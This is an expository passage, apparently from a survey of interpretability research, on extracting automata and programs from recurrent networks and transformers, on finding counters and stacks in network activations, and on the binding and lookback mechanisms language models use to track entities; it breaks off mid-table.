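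### Building a machine from queries

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a finite-state machine from a "teacher", here the trained network, that answers two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it is not, returns a counterexample, which is a string on which the machine gives the wrong answer.

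L* records the answers in a table. Each row is a string and each column is an ending, and the cell contains the network's verdict on the string followed by the ending. Rows with identical entries count as one state. Suppose that a network accepts exactly those strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is divisible by three. The completed table looks like this:

| String | With nothing added | With 1 added |
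|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| 0 | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject |
| 10 | reject | reject |
| 11 | reject | accept |
| 110 | reject | accept |
| 111 | accept | reject |

At first the table has only one column, in which nothing is added to the row's string. The network accepts both the empty string and 0, so these share a state. It rejects 1, which therefore needs a second state. L* adds the rows 10 and 11 to find the transitions out of the second state. The network rejects both, so they belong to the second state too. Every state now has a transition for every symbol, and L* proposes a two-state machine that accepts strings with no 1 and rejects all others.

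The string 111 is a counterexample to this machine, because the network accepts it and the machine doesn't. The machine wrongly treats 1 and 11 as the same state. Appending 1 distinguishes them, since the network rejects 11 and accepts 111, so L* adds 1 to the table as a new ending. The row for 11 now differs from all the others, which gives a third state. Its extension by 0 has the same entries as 11, and its extension by 1 has the same entries as the empty string. The machine now has three states, one for each remainder when the number of 1s is divided by three, and it is correct. The process used membership queries on eleven different strings, none longer than four symbols.

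The experimenter can answer a membership query simply by running the network, but this can't settle an equivalence query with certainty, because that query covers infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore use the hidden states to search for a counterexample. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, starting with just one, and run the network and the proposed machine side by side on progressively longer strings, recording which region matches which state of the machine.

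If the network and the machine disagree on a string, the search has found its counterexample. One region may also correspond to two different states of the machine. L* always proposes a minimal machine, so there must be some ending that the machine accepts from one of those states and rejects from the other. Weiss and colleagues add that ending to the strings that led to the region and run the network on them. If the network disagrees with the machine on any of these strings, that string is a counterexample. If it agrees on all of them, the region was too coarse, and Weiss and colleagues split it in two.

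This search never returns a false counterexample, but it can miss a real one because it stops following a string when it enters a region it has already explored. For example, if the hidden states after 1 and after 11 fell in the same region, the search would stop at 11 without trying 111 and would approve the wrong two-state machine. As a precaution, Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer than the later ones, cutting along about ten dimensions at once to give up to 1,024 regions. They also supply one accepted and one rejected string as possible counterexamples. Even so, one of their extractions stopped at a two-state machine that matched its network poorly.

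### How far queries answer Kolen

L* groups strings by how the network responds when more symbols follow. This is the definition of a state that Kolen insisted on, limited to the endings in the table. L* separates two states only if the network has classified actual strings differently, so dividing the hidden space more finely cannot create spurious states. Most of the objection therefore no longer applies to a network that behaves like a machine with a few states.

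The division still affects when the search stops. The search that produced the poor two-state machine stopped too early. As a remedy, Weiss and colleagues suggest a finer first split, which is again the observer's choice. They also note that agreement between the machine and the divided hidden space does not guarantee that the machine is equivalent to the network.

The stopping point matters most when no small machine fits the network. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to accept strings of letters and round brackets in which the brackets balance. With each counterexample, L* produced a machine that handled brackets nested one level deeper, reaching a depth of eight within 400 seconds. The number of states therefore depends partly on how long the experimenter runs the extraction, and a network that used a counter could produce the same series of ever larger machines.

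The method works well on networks that do behave like small machines. Weiss and colleagues trained networks with hidden states of 50 to 500 numbers on random ten-state machines. Within 30 seconds of extraction, nearly all the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states, and on average they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. Cutting each neuron's range in two instead, as in the clustering method, often produced more than 60,000 states in 1,000 seconds without completing a machine.

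The counterexamples also exposed mistakes in networks that had looked perfect. One of the bracket networks classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly but accepted an unbalanced string that the search found. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted strings with no @ sign, such as 5x.nem. L* then proposed a machine with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. So a failed extraction can still show that a network has not learned the intended rule, even if it doesn't usably describe what the network learned instead.

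### From states to a readable program

L* numbers the states of the machine it extracts but doesn't indicate what they stand for. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, derived short Python programs from the hidden states of recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. For 16 of their 62 tasks, a hidden state consisting of a single number was enough.

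MIPS then simplifies the network without changing its answers. When the update is linear, it has the form

h(t) = W h(t−1) + V u(t) + b

and any invertible matrix A gives an equivalent network with h′ = A h, W′ = A W A⁻¹, V′ = A V and b′ = A b, provided that the output layer changes to match. MIPS picks an A that makes W nearly diagonal, so that the numbers in the hidden state interact as little as possible. Further steps remove other redundancies and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that added up the last five numbers it had seen, the program extracted without simplification had updates such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. With simplification, the program just stored the last five numbers and added them.

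The next step turns hidden vectors into whole numbers, using what Michaud and colleagues call an integer autoencoder. It looks for a regular grid on which all the vectors lie. In one dimension, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are separated by multiples of 1.5, so they equal 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and the program can store 1, 2, 4 and 5 instead. If the network works with bits, the vectors form clusters whose number is a power of two, and MIPS tries every way of labelling the clusters with bits.

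With these labels, MIPS can write the network's update as a table that gives the next state for every state and input. It then uses symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to replace the table with the simplest formula it can find. In a network that added two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden vectors fell into four clusters, and MIPS labelled each with an output bit and a carry bit. As in the addition taught at school, the new carry is 1 when the old carry and the next digits of the two numbers add up to more than 1.

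MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, producing a completely accurate program for each. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30, including 11 that MIPS did not, and failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts at each task and saw one pair of ten-item lists, whereas the networks trained on thousands of examples at every step. Michaud and colleagues present the comparison only as a sign that the two approaches complement each other. They also excluded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS's success rate of roughly half applies only to networks already known to work.

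Some failures came from noise in hidden states that nearly formed a grid. A few entries in the table were off by a whole number, and no simple formula fitted them all. Other failures came from networks that used continuous quantities and so had no finite set of states to recover, as in the tasks of finding the most frequent number so far. MIPS solved addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, and it failed on balanced brackets.

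### Extraction from transformers

Two papers from 2024 extended L* to transformers, which carry no hidden state from one symbol to the next. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) used the final vector from which the transformer computes its output. Its version of L* builds Moore machines, which are finite-state machines with an output label on each state, so it also covers transformers trained to do more than accept or reject.

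The experiments used one-layer transformers trained on seven languages, with three runs for each. The training strings had 32 symbols and the test strings had 100. For the six languages the transformers learned, the extraction returned the target machine in 17 of 18 runs. On parity, the seventh language, the transformers answered correctly for about the first 17 symbols on average and did no better than chance near the end of the test strings. The extraction still returned the correct parity machine in two of three runs. Across all three runs, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers' answers at the last ten positions only 49.6% of the time. The search presumably accepted the machines before it reached strings long enough for them to disagree with the transformers.

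Extraction revealed more about transformers trained only on strings in the language. Many finite-state machines have a garbage state, from which no further input can lead to acceptance. For the language of strings made up entirely of 1s, a single 0 puts the machine in its garbage state. Transformers trained only on accepted strings had no examples of this, and they scored zero on the last ten positions of a test set that included rejected strings. The extracted machine matched the transformers' behavior perfectly. It was the target machine without its garbage state, which in this case leaves a single state that accepts everything.

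A common scoring method can hide this error. In character prediction, the transformer predicts at each position which symbols may come next. Sequence accuracy counts a string as accepted if every symbol in it was among those predicted and the string may end where it does. Nothing after the first forbidden symbol affects the score. Adriaensen and Maene argue that a transformer can therefore score perfectly even if it has learned the wrong language. Take brackets nested at most one deep, with 0 for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one. The string 001 is not allowed. Now take a walker on two squares who starts on the left, moves right at 0 and left at 1, and stays in place when blocked by a wall. After 001 the walker is back on the starting square, so the walker's machine accepts the string. But if the transformer correctly predicts that a second 0 may not follow the first, the string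 counts as rejected, and the score doesn't distinguish the walker's machine from the bracket machine.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate both the classifications and the final vectors of a BERT-type transformer, then ran L* on the recurrent network. When the transformer had learned its language perfectly, the extracted machine matched it on every test string. On binary numbers divisible by three, the transformer performed at chance and the machine matched it 69% of the time. The machines for languages like this one had around 30 states, which Zhang and colleagues read as a sign that the transformers had memorised particular sequences. Because these machines often failed to match the transformers, the extra states could also come from the imitation or from L*, which handles noise poorly.

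Their result for parity is difficult to interpret. The machine agreed with the transformer 99.6% of the time, but L* built the machine from an imitation of the transformer that agreed with it only 49.9% of the time. If the transformer gave nearly the same answer to every string, a trivial machine could easily match it, but that would not explain why the imitation matched it so poorly. Adriaensen and Maene object to the method more generally, arguing that the machine's states correspond to those of the imitation and not to anything in the transformer.

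### Which claims an extracted machine supports

A machine built from queries is evidence that its outputs match the network's on the strings the search covered, but it cannot show how the network computes them. L* returns the smallest machine for a language, so it would return the same two-state machine for a parity network whether the network flipped a bit, counted the 1s or combined pairs in a tree. For the same reason, it would not reveal the tree-shaped state tracking that Li and colleagues found.

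The gap is even wider for transformers. Adding a symbol to the input starts a new computation over the whole string, so no step inside these transformers corresponds to a single transition of the machine. A program that describes a transformer's actual steps needs operations that match attention and layers, like those in the language RASP.

Methods that start from hidden states can support stronger claims. If the clusters are clean, the state can be decoded from them. In a recurrent network, earlier symbols can affect later answers only through the hidden state. If all the vectors in each cluster lead to the same next cluster and the same output, the clusters account for everything that matters from one step to the next, at least on the recorded strings. Longer strings may still produce vectors outside these clusters. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that their extracted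 program adds binary numbers of any length correctly, but the proof does not cover the network the program came from.

The labels also need testing. MIPS matched clusters to pairs of bits by looking for the shortest program, so the name "carry bit" is a hypothesis about the network. An experimenter could test it with an interchange intervention, replacing the hidden state with one from a run that has the same output bit but a different carry, and checking whether the next digit of the sum changes as the program predicts.

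## Looking for counters, stacks and tapes

L* produced larger and larger machines for the networks that Weiss and colleagues trained on balanced brackets. Those networks might have contained a counter or a stack, or only something that behaves like one up to a certain nesting depth.

### Following the depth of a string

The depth at any point in a string of brackets is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. For ([]()), the depth and the stack change as follows.

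| Symbol read | Depth | Stack, from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | ( |
| [ | 2 | ( [ |
| ] | 1 | ( |
| ( | 2 | ( ( |
| ) | 1 | ( |
| ) | 0 | empty |

The depth is 2 after the second symbol and again after the fourth, but the next closing bracket has to be ] in one case and ) in the other. A counter holds the same value at both points, so it can't determine which bracket is needed. Finding the depth in a network's activations is therefore not evidence of a stack. To show a stack, one would also have to find the kind of bracket at every level, not just the top one.

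With one kind of bracket, a finite-state machine needs D + 1 states to track nesting depth up to a limit of D. With two kinds, it needs a state for every possible stack, or 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 states for a depth limit of four.

A true counter updates its memory in the same way at every value, by adding one, so seeing it go from 3 to 4 is enough to predict how it will go from 70 to 71. A bounded imitation learns a separate transition for each depth and has none for depths missing from its training. It should therefore fail soon after the training range ends, whereas a slightly inaccurate counter should drift slowly and fail much later.

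Numerical precision also limits the stacks a network can store. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, discuss a construction that packs a stack of bits into a single number g. To push a 0, it replaces g with g/4 + 1/4. Starting from 0, this gives 0.25, 0.3125, 0.328, 0.332 and so on, with each push changing g by only a quarter as much as the last. An ordinary 32-bit number runs out of precision after about 15 pushes. They also think training is unlikely to find such a carefully arranged solution.

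### Memory built into the network

The easiest stacks to study are those that the designers put there. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, gave a recurrent network one or more external stacks. At each step the network, acting as a controller, outputs a weight for pushing and a weight for popping, which add up to one. The new top of the stack is

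top(t) = push · new(t) + pop · second(t−1)

where new(t) is a value that the controller computes and second(t−1) is the item that was just below the top. If push is 1, the new value goes on top. If pop is 1, the item below moves up. Weights in between give a blend of the two, which makes it possible to train the controller by small adjustments. In their experiments on simple algorithms, Joulin and Mikolov also removed the direct connection from one hidden state to the next, so the stacks were the only memory.

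One network with two stacks learned sequences of n a's followed by 2n b's. It pushes onto the first stack while it reads a's. For roughly the first half of the b's, it pops the first stack and pushes onto the second. It then pops the second stack until a stored value of 0.56 reaches the top, and then predicts that the next symbol is an a. A printed table of actions and top values shows these steps. Networks of this type, trained on values of n below 20, predicted the sequences correctly for every n up to 60.

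The blending causes errors on long sequences. A stack network trained on sequences of n a's, m b's and n + m c's was right for 43.3% of the lengths tested. When Joulin and Mikolov rounded its actions to whole pushes and pops, it was right for all of them. So, strictly speaking, the exact stack program describes the rounded network.

A network with ten stacks learned to add binary numbers. Joulin and Mikolov offer the interpretation that one stack kept track of the stage of the sum, others held the digits, and another switched between two values that served as the carry. An experimenter could test whether that last stack held the carry by changing its value partway through a sum and checking the next digit.

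A network can also use a built-in stack for something else. When Joulin and Mikolov trained a network with stacks on a standard collection of ordinary text, the stacks came to hold a mixture of recent words, with older words given less weight.

A Neural Turing Machine has something closer to a tape. In this design, which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, introduced, a controller reads from and writes to a table of numbered locations. At each step it assigns every location i a weight w(i), and the weights add up to one. What it reads is the weighted average

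r = Σ w(i) · M(i)

where M(i) is the vector stored at location i. The controller can choose the weights by content, favouring locations whose vectors resemble a key, or by shifting the previous weights along the table. Researchers can plot the weights over time and see where the machine reads and writes.

When the machine copied a sequence, the plots showed it writing each vector to the next location, then returning to the start and reading the locations in the same order. Graves and colleagues summarised this as a short program with two loops. The machine had trained on sequences of up to 20 vectors. When given one of 120, it made a few local errors and duplicated one vector, which pushed all the later ones back by a step. A program that steps through an array could produce the same duplication if it failed to advance once. The table had 128 locations, and sequences longer than that overwrote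 their own beginnings.

The plots show the route through memory, but not how the controller chooses it. In another task the machine had to output a sequence a given number of times and then an end marker. It had trained on up to ten repetitions. When asked for more, it kept copying fairly accurately but output an end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. The plots show the machine repeating the loop, but not how it keeps count or why the count fails. Graves and colleagues remark that memory accesses are usually easier to interpret than a recurrent controller's internal state, so a controller without internal state often makes the machine more transparent.

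Graves and colleagues gave a machine a list of items, then showed it one of them and asked for the next. The machine had written a compressed summary at the end of each item. When the query came, it computed the same summary again, found the location with the matching content and moved one place along. This route is easy to miss at first, because the machine seems to jump straight to the answer. The plots do not show how the controller compresses an item.

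### LSTM cells that count

An LSTM has no external memory, but it has a cell, a set of numbers that it updates separately from the rest of its state. For each number c in the cell, the update is

c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · v(t)

Here f and i are gates between 0 and 1, and v(t) is a proposed change between −1 and 1. With both gates at 1, the cell adds v(t) to its old value, so it counts up when v(t) = 1 and down when v(t) = −1. With f at 1 and i at 0, the cell keeps its value, and with both at 0, it resets to zero. A network can hold these settings fairly easily because they are all at the extremes of the gates' ranges.

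Many researchers had treated the GRU as nearly equivalent to the LSTM. The GRU updates each number in its state by taking a weighted average of the old value and a proposed value between −1 and 1. The result always stays in that range, so at finite precision a single number cannot count without limit.

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU to recognise n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM worked correctly up to n = 256. Plots of its cell state showed certain values rising steadily during the a's and falling during the b's. The GRU had no clear counting dimension, and it accepted strings with one b too many when n was above 38, well within its training range.

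The LSTM's mistakes are evidence for a counter. Beyond n = 256, it began rejecting the correct strings and accepting those with one extra b. Weiss and colleagues explain that the gates stop slightly short of their extremes, so the cell might go up by 0.99 for each a but down by only 0.98 for each b. At those rates, a hundred of each would leave the cell at 1 instead of 0, and it would take another b to bring it down. The real network drifted more slowly, but in the same direction. An experimenter could test this account directly by adding 5 to the cell halfway through and checking whether the network required about five more b's.

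Counters can't fully replace a stack. Weiss and colleagues show that a machine with any fixed number of counters, reading its input once, can't recognise strings whose second half mirrors the first, such as 112=211. In an earlier prediction task with such strings, Joulin and Mikolov found that LSTMs, unlike the stack networks, did not seem to generalise to longer ones.

### Counting characters in a language model

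All of these networks were small and trained for a single task. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues looked for a counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general language model from Anthropic, where they work (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2026). Much of the text such models train on has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line will break, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the maximum width, and the length of the next word. Its input consists of tokens, which are not labelled with their lengths.

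A linear probe on the residual stream after an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that these averages lie on a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variation. The model therefore doesn't store the count along a single direction, despite the linear probe's accuracy.

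If 150 positions were represented along a straight line instead of a curve, either neighbouring counts would be too close to distinguish or the largest counts would need enormous vectors. A curve can also be rotated to match another curve, which is how the model compares the count with the width. Certain attention heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so they attend to the previous newline when the line of text is nearly full. One such head would give similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish these cases.

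Five heads in the first layer roughly estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last newline, at about four characters per token, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Heads in the next layer refine the result. No component adds one for each character. The probes are typically off by about five characters, and the count becomes coarser as the line gets longer. This mechanism seems closer to a bounded imitation than to the LSTM's counter, although it serves the same purpose.

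Gurnee and colleagues then deleted the six-dimensional subspace, which made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. They also took a passage whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Making this replacement within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

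They also used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads attend to the string @@ in records of code changes, where it can mark a new starting point. Inserting @@ in the ordinary passage, without changing the line's length, drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and newline usually remained the top prediction.

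These results are good evidence that the model uses the count, but they do not describe the full program. The most detailed replacements were made on one passage. The account of the counting omits the MLPs, whose effect on the count was about a quarter of the attention heads' effect. Gurnee and colleagues also do not determine how the model chooses a line width from several earlier lines or how it handles words of more than one token.

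Their first attempt, using only probes and patching, made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of position and line width. They found the right ones with a dictionary of features, a large set of directions learned automatically from the model's activations.

### Why a stack need not show in the attention

For a transformer that matches brackets, the obvious sign of a stack would be an attention head that attends from each position to the last unclosed bracket. Earlier researchers had observed such patterns and shown how to build a transformer that produces them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether a transformer must produce these patterns to solve the task. They studied bounded Dyck languages, whose strings contain several kinds of bracket nested up to a maximum depth.

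Their main theorem concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer gives each bracket a vector e that depends only on its kind and depth. Let o be an opening bracket and c its matching closing bracket, and let x and y be any two closing brackets from which the second layer might be looking back. With K and Q as the second layer's key and query matrices, the condition is

(e(o) − e(c))ᵀ Kᵀ Q (e(x) − e(y)) = 0

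The gap between the attention scores of o and c must be the same from every closing bracket, so that their contributions can cancel at each one. Under mild assumptions, a transformer that predicts perfectly at every length must meet this balance condition. Whenever the condition holds, suitable values and a suitable final MLP can solve the task.

The proof of necessity starts from the fact that a matched pair, such as [], has no effect on what may come later. Inserting the same pair repeatedly into a string that ends in a closing bracket, with other brackets still open, therefore leaves the correct prediction unchanged. If each pair contributed even slightly to the attention output, enough pairs would outweigh everything else once the network rescaled the total. The output would then no longer depend on which bracket was still open, and the network would get some strings wrong. So each pair's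 contribution must be exactly zero.

A head that gives every position equal weight meets the condition. Suppose that each opening bracket contributes a vector for its kind and depth, and that the matching closing bracket contributes the same vector with a minus sign. For the string ([]( the total is

u + v − v + w = u + w

where u stands for a round bracket at depth 1, v for a square bracket at depth 2 and w for a round bracket at depth 2. This is the stack in the fourth row of the table above. The network has the full contents of the stack, yet its attention pattern is completely flat. Since each combination of kind and depth needs its own direction, this stack is bounded in depth, but the string can be as long as one likes.

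Single weight matrices are no more reliable. Wen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large transformer with random weights almost certainly contains a close approximation of any given smaller one. Setting some of the large transformer's weights to zero uncovers the approximation. For any matrix in the large transformer, this method can uncover two networks that compute different functions but are identical in that matrix, so inspecting it alone could not tell them apart. The proof does not show that ordinary training produces such pairs.

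The attention experiments do use ordinary training. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of four. All the models predicted the closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. The researchers compared patterns from 40 random starting points by summing the squared differences between them. The average sum was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's kind and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so a more restricted design can make the solutions much more alike.

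The balance condition predicted performance better than the appearance of the attention patterns did. Networks that violated the condition more tended to be less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Training networks to give the same output with and without extra matched pairs of brackets at the start of a string reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

A clear attention pattern can also mislead. In a one-layer transformer that had learned to copy its input, the head appeared to attend only to closing brackets, which does not help with copying. The residual stream can carry each symbol to the output without attention.

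None of this rules out finding a stack by studying how a model's parts work together. Wen and colleagues say their results do not conflict with circuit-level work on a particular model. Later sections describe both a program decompiled from a bracket-matching transformer and bracket circuits in models whose weights are mostly zero.

### Written steps as a tape

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, can store information in the text it writes. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained transformers similar to GPT-2 to track the state of three machines with 60 states each, including A5. The model receives all the actions and then writes the state after each one. Each step requires only the last state it wrote and the next action, so the model does not have to fit a long computation into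 a fixed number of layers.

Activation patching on A5 pointed mainly to the late MLPs at the position of the last written state. Certain attention heads brought in the next action. There are 3,600 state-action pairs, and 60 of them lead to each next state. Many neurons in the late MLPs were active on roughly the pairs that lead to one particular state, and Zhang and colleagues could assign 90% of the last layer's neurons to a state this way. Prompts activated nearly the same neurons when they led to the same state, and almost entirely different ones when they didn't.

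The researchers put false states into the written record to find out which part of it the model used. Errors in earlier states made almost no difference, but an error in the last written state reduced accuracy to 0.017, so the model depends on that entry. That accuracy doesn't show that the model applied the right transition to the false state, because random guessing among 60 states would score about the same. Testing this would require counting how often the model wrote the state that correctly follows from the false one.

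A model can also keep track of states in its activations, in addition to the written record. After training on examples with false last states, the model reached an accuracy of 0.896 on them, and probes could read the true previous state from its activations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it retrieved this state from its computation at the previous step. Models trained on records with some states left out also held the two states after the one they were about to write.

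A chain of thought is a limited tape, because the model can add to the end but cannot overwrite what it has written. The program that Zhang and colleagues found using it is a finite-state machine that reads back only one entry. The Neural Turing Machine has a movable memory, but its designers built that in. None of these studies found an ordinary trained model that moves along a tape in both directions and rewrites it.

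The models still fail on sequences longer than those they trained on. In one experiment, models trained on sequences of up to 20 actions got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 53% at length 23 and none at length 30, while an LSTM made no errors. The transition rule is the same at every step, so a model that had learned it should also work on longer sequences. Perhaps the attention head that has to fetch the next action at each step reads from the wrong position in longer inputs. Sorting the late neurons by state does not test this.

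## Locating pointers in language models

Suppose a language model is given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and then asked "Who loves pie?" To answer correctly, it needs activations that pair Ann with pie and Pete with jam, because a list of the words alone would fit either pairing. It also needs a way to find the right pair when it gets the question. Tang and colleagues found that their model gathered the facts about a box only then.

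A language model could answer a question about a text by following a pointer. It would first compute a reference at the question, such as "the person in the second clause", and a later layer would use the reference to fetch the name. An interchange intervention can distinguish this from carrying the name itself. An experimenter takes a run where the correct answer is "Ann", the person in the second clause, and copies the activations at the end of the question into a run on "Tim loves ale, Joe loves tea. Who loves ale?" If the activations hold the name, the model will now answer "Ann". If they hold a reference to the second clause, it will answer "Joe", which neither run gives by itself.

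### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks both members of a pair with the same tag, which they call a binding ID. In their main task, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then has to name the city where one of them lives. Alice and France would carry the tag 0, and Bob and Thailand would carry the tag 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country with Bob's tag.

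In their account, the tag is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word:

activation at the name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at the country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is the number of the pair. The vectors b(k) and c(k) can differ, as long as later layers treat them as a match. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference c(1) − c(0) by averaging the activations at each country over many texts and subtracting the first country's average from the second's. Adding this difference at France and subtracting it at Thailand should swap the two tags without changing the countries. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

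LLaMA-30B did this almost without exception. Its accuracy, scored against the original text, fell from at least 99% before the exchange to at most 3% after it. Accuracy would have fallen to about 50% if the edit had only damaged the model, so a score near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging the names' tags instead had the same effect. Exchanging both sets of tags makes the pairs match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%, as expected. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

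Two further predictions of this account also held. Replacing the activations at one country with those from the same place in another text changed the answer only for the person paired with that country. Swapping the position information attached to the names, or to the countries, made little difference. The tag therefore reflects which pair a word belongs to rather than its distance from the question.

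Feng and Steinhardt also removed the tags and added back mixtures of the tag vectors. Many mixtures worked as tags, including some with negative weights, but when the two tags were close together the model did little better than guessing. Tags from one task often worked in another. On texts with three pairs, where guessing would score 33%, the capitals task's own tags gave 88% accuracy, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from short biographies gave 47%. The intended swaps worked better in larger models. The mechanism isn't universal, since the model solved one question-answering task in a different way.

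These experiments changed the tags at the names and countries and held the activations for the rest of the text fixed. They show what the model stores, but not how it makes the tags or how it retrieves the matching item when asked a question.

### The lookback mechanism

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the retrieval itself and found a four-part pattern they call a lookback.

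- The source reference is a piece of information that identifies an item, such as "first character".
- The address is a copy of the source reference at the earlier token where the needed information is stored.
- The pointer is another copy, at the later token where the model needs that information.
- The payload is the information itself, stored beside the address.

An attention head at the later token turns the pointer into a query, and the address contributes to the key at the earlier token. The query and key match, so the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload forward. Both tokens need a copy of the reference, which distinguishes a lookback from an induction head. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this arrangement helps because a model processes the text before the question, and facts stored with addresses can be retrieved for whatever question follows.

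Their stories have two characters who each fill a container with a drink, unaware of what the other does. Each story is followed by a question about what one character believes a container holds. In these stories, the references are ordering IDs, which record whether a character, container or drink came first or second. Prakash and colleagues credit the idea to Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. Answering the question takes two lookbacks, one after the other.

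| | Address, at the drink's token | Pointer, at the final token | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | Ordering IDs of the character and container | The same IDs, taken from the question | The drink's ordering ID |
| Answer lookback | The drink's ordering ID | The same ID, fetched by the binding lookback | The drink itself |

The payload of the binding lookback is the pointer of the answer lookback. If the question is about the second character and the second container, the binding lookback returns "second drink", and the answer lookback returns "coffee".

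### A swap that gives a third answer

The most informative test is of the answer lookback. In the original story, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee. The question is about Carla's drink, so the answer is coffee. In the counterfactual story, Carla pours tea first and then Bob pours another new drink, so the answer to the same question is tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final token of the counterfactual run into the original run at the same layer, then read the new answer. Each view of what the activations hold predicts a particular answer.

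| Content of the patched activations | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| The word "tea" | Tea |
| A reference to the first drink | Beer |
| A reference to Carla | Coffee |
| Nothing that bears on the answer | Coffee |

In Llama-3-70B, patching at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer". Neither run gives that answer without the patch, and the word "beer" does not occur in the counterfactual story, so the patch can't have carried it over. The patch supplied a reference to the first drink, and the model applied it to the original story. After layer 56, the same patch changed the answer to "tea" in every case. The model therefore follows the pointer between layers 52 and 56.

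Each of these tests used 80 cases, all of which the model answered correctly without patching. The pattern is strong evidence that the model uses a pointer in stories of this kind. However, a story with two drinks has only one possible wrong answer, so the tests can't show how precise the pointer is. A pointer that meant "somewhere near the beginning" would also have produced beer.

The binding lookback is harder to test because changing its source reference changes the address and the pointer in the same way, so they still match and the answer should stay the same. Prakash and colleagues therefore swapped the activations at the characters and containers while holding those at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change. When they made the swap between layers 20 and 34, the answer switched to the other drink. As the account predicts, the answer did not switch when they let the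 activations at the drinks change too.

In another test, they swapped in activations at the drinks' tokens from a second run with the story's two sentences in the opposite order. Between layers 33 and 38, this also made the model answer with the other drink, so by then the drinks' tokens hold both the address and the drink's ordering ID. In earlier layers it didn't, because the swap mainly carried over the words for the drinks.

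Some stories also state whether one character can see the other's actions. Prakash and colleagues found signs of a third lookback, which connects this statement to the question. They patched in activations from a story where the character could see, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the other character's drink. Patching the statement about visibility worked only between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did. This pattern would be expected if an address and a pointer have to match. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what this lookback retrieves.

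### What longer lists revealed

In both studies, the model seemed to find a pair mainly by its place in the order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this explanation on lists of up to 20 groups and found that it failed in the middle of the list. The paper compared three ways a model might retrieve an item.

The positional mechanism uses the number of the group, as in "the food in the second clause". The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, as in "the food that goes with Ann". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer's own token, as in "the place where pie is". The opening example shows why a model might need the reflexive mechanism, even though it sounds circular because the model would have to identify pie before looking it up.

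A transformer of this kind can only pass information from left to right. In "Ann loves pie", the token for Ann comes first, so its activations can't include the fact that she loves pie. A search for a token marked "pie" would find the food and miss the name. But the token for pie can hold a reference to Ann, which the model can fetch when asked who loves pie and follow back to her name. The question "What does Ann love?" doesn't need this extra step, because the token for pie comes after Ann and can carry her name as its address.

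To separate the three mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts like these.

| Clause | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
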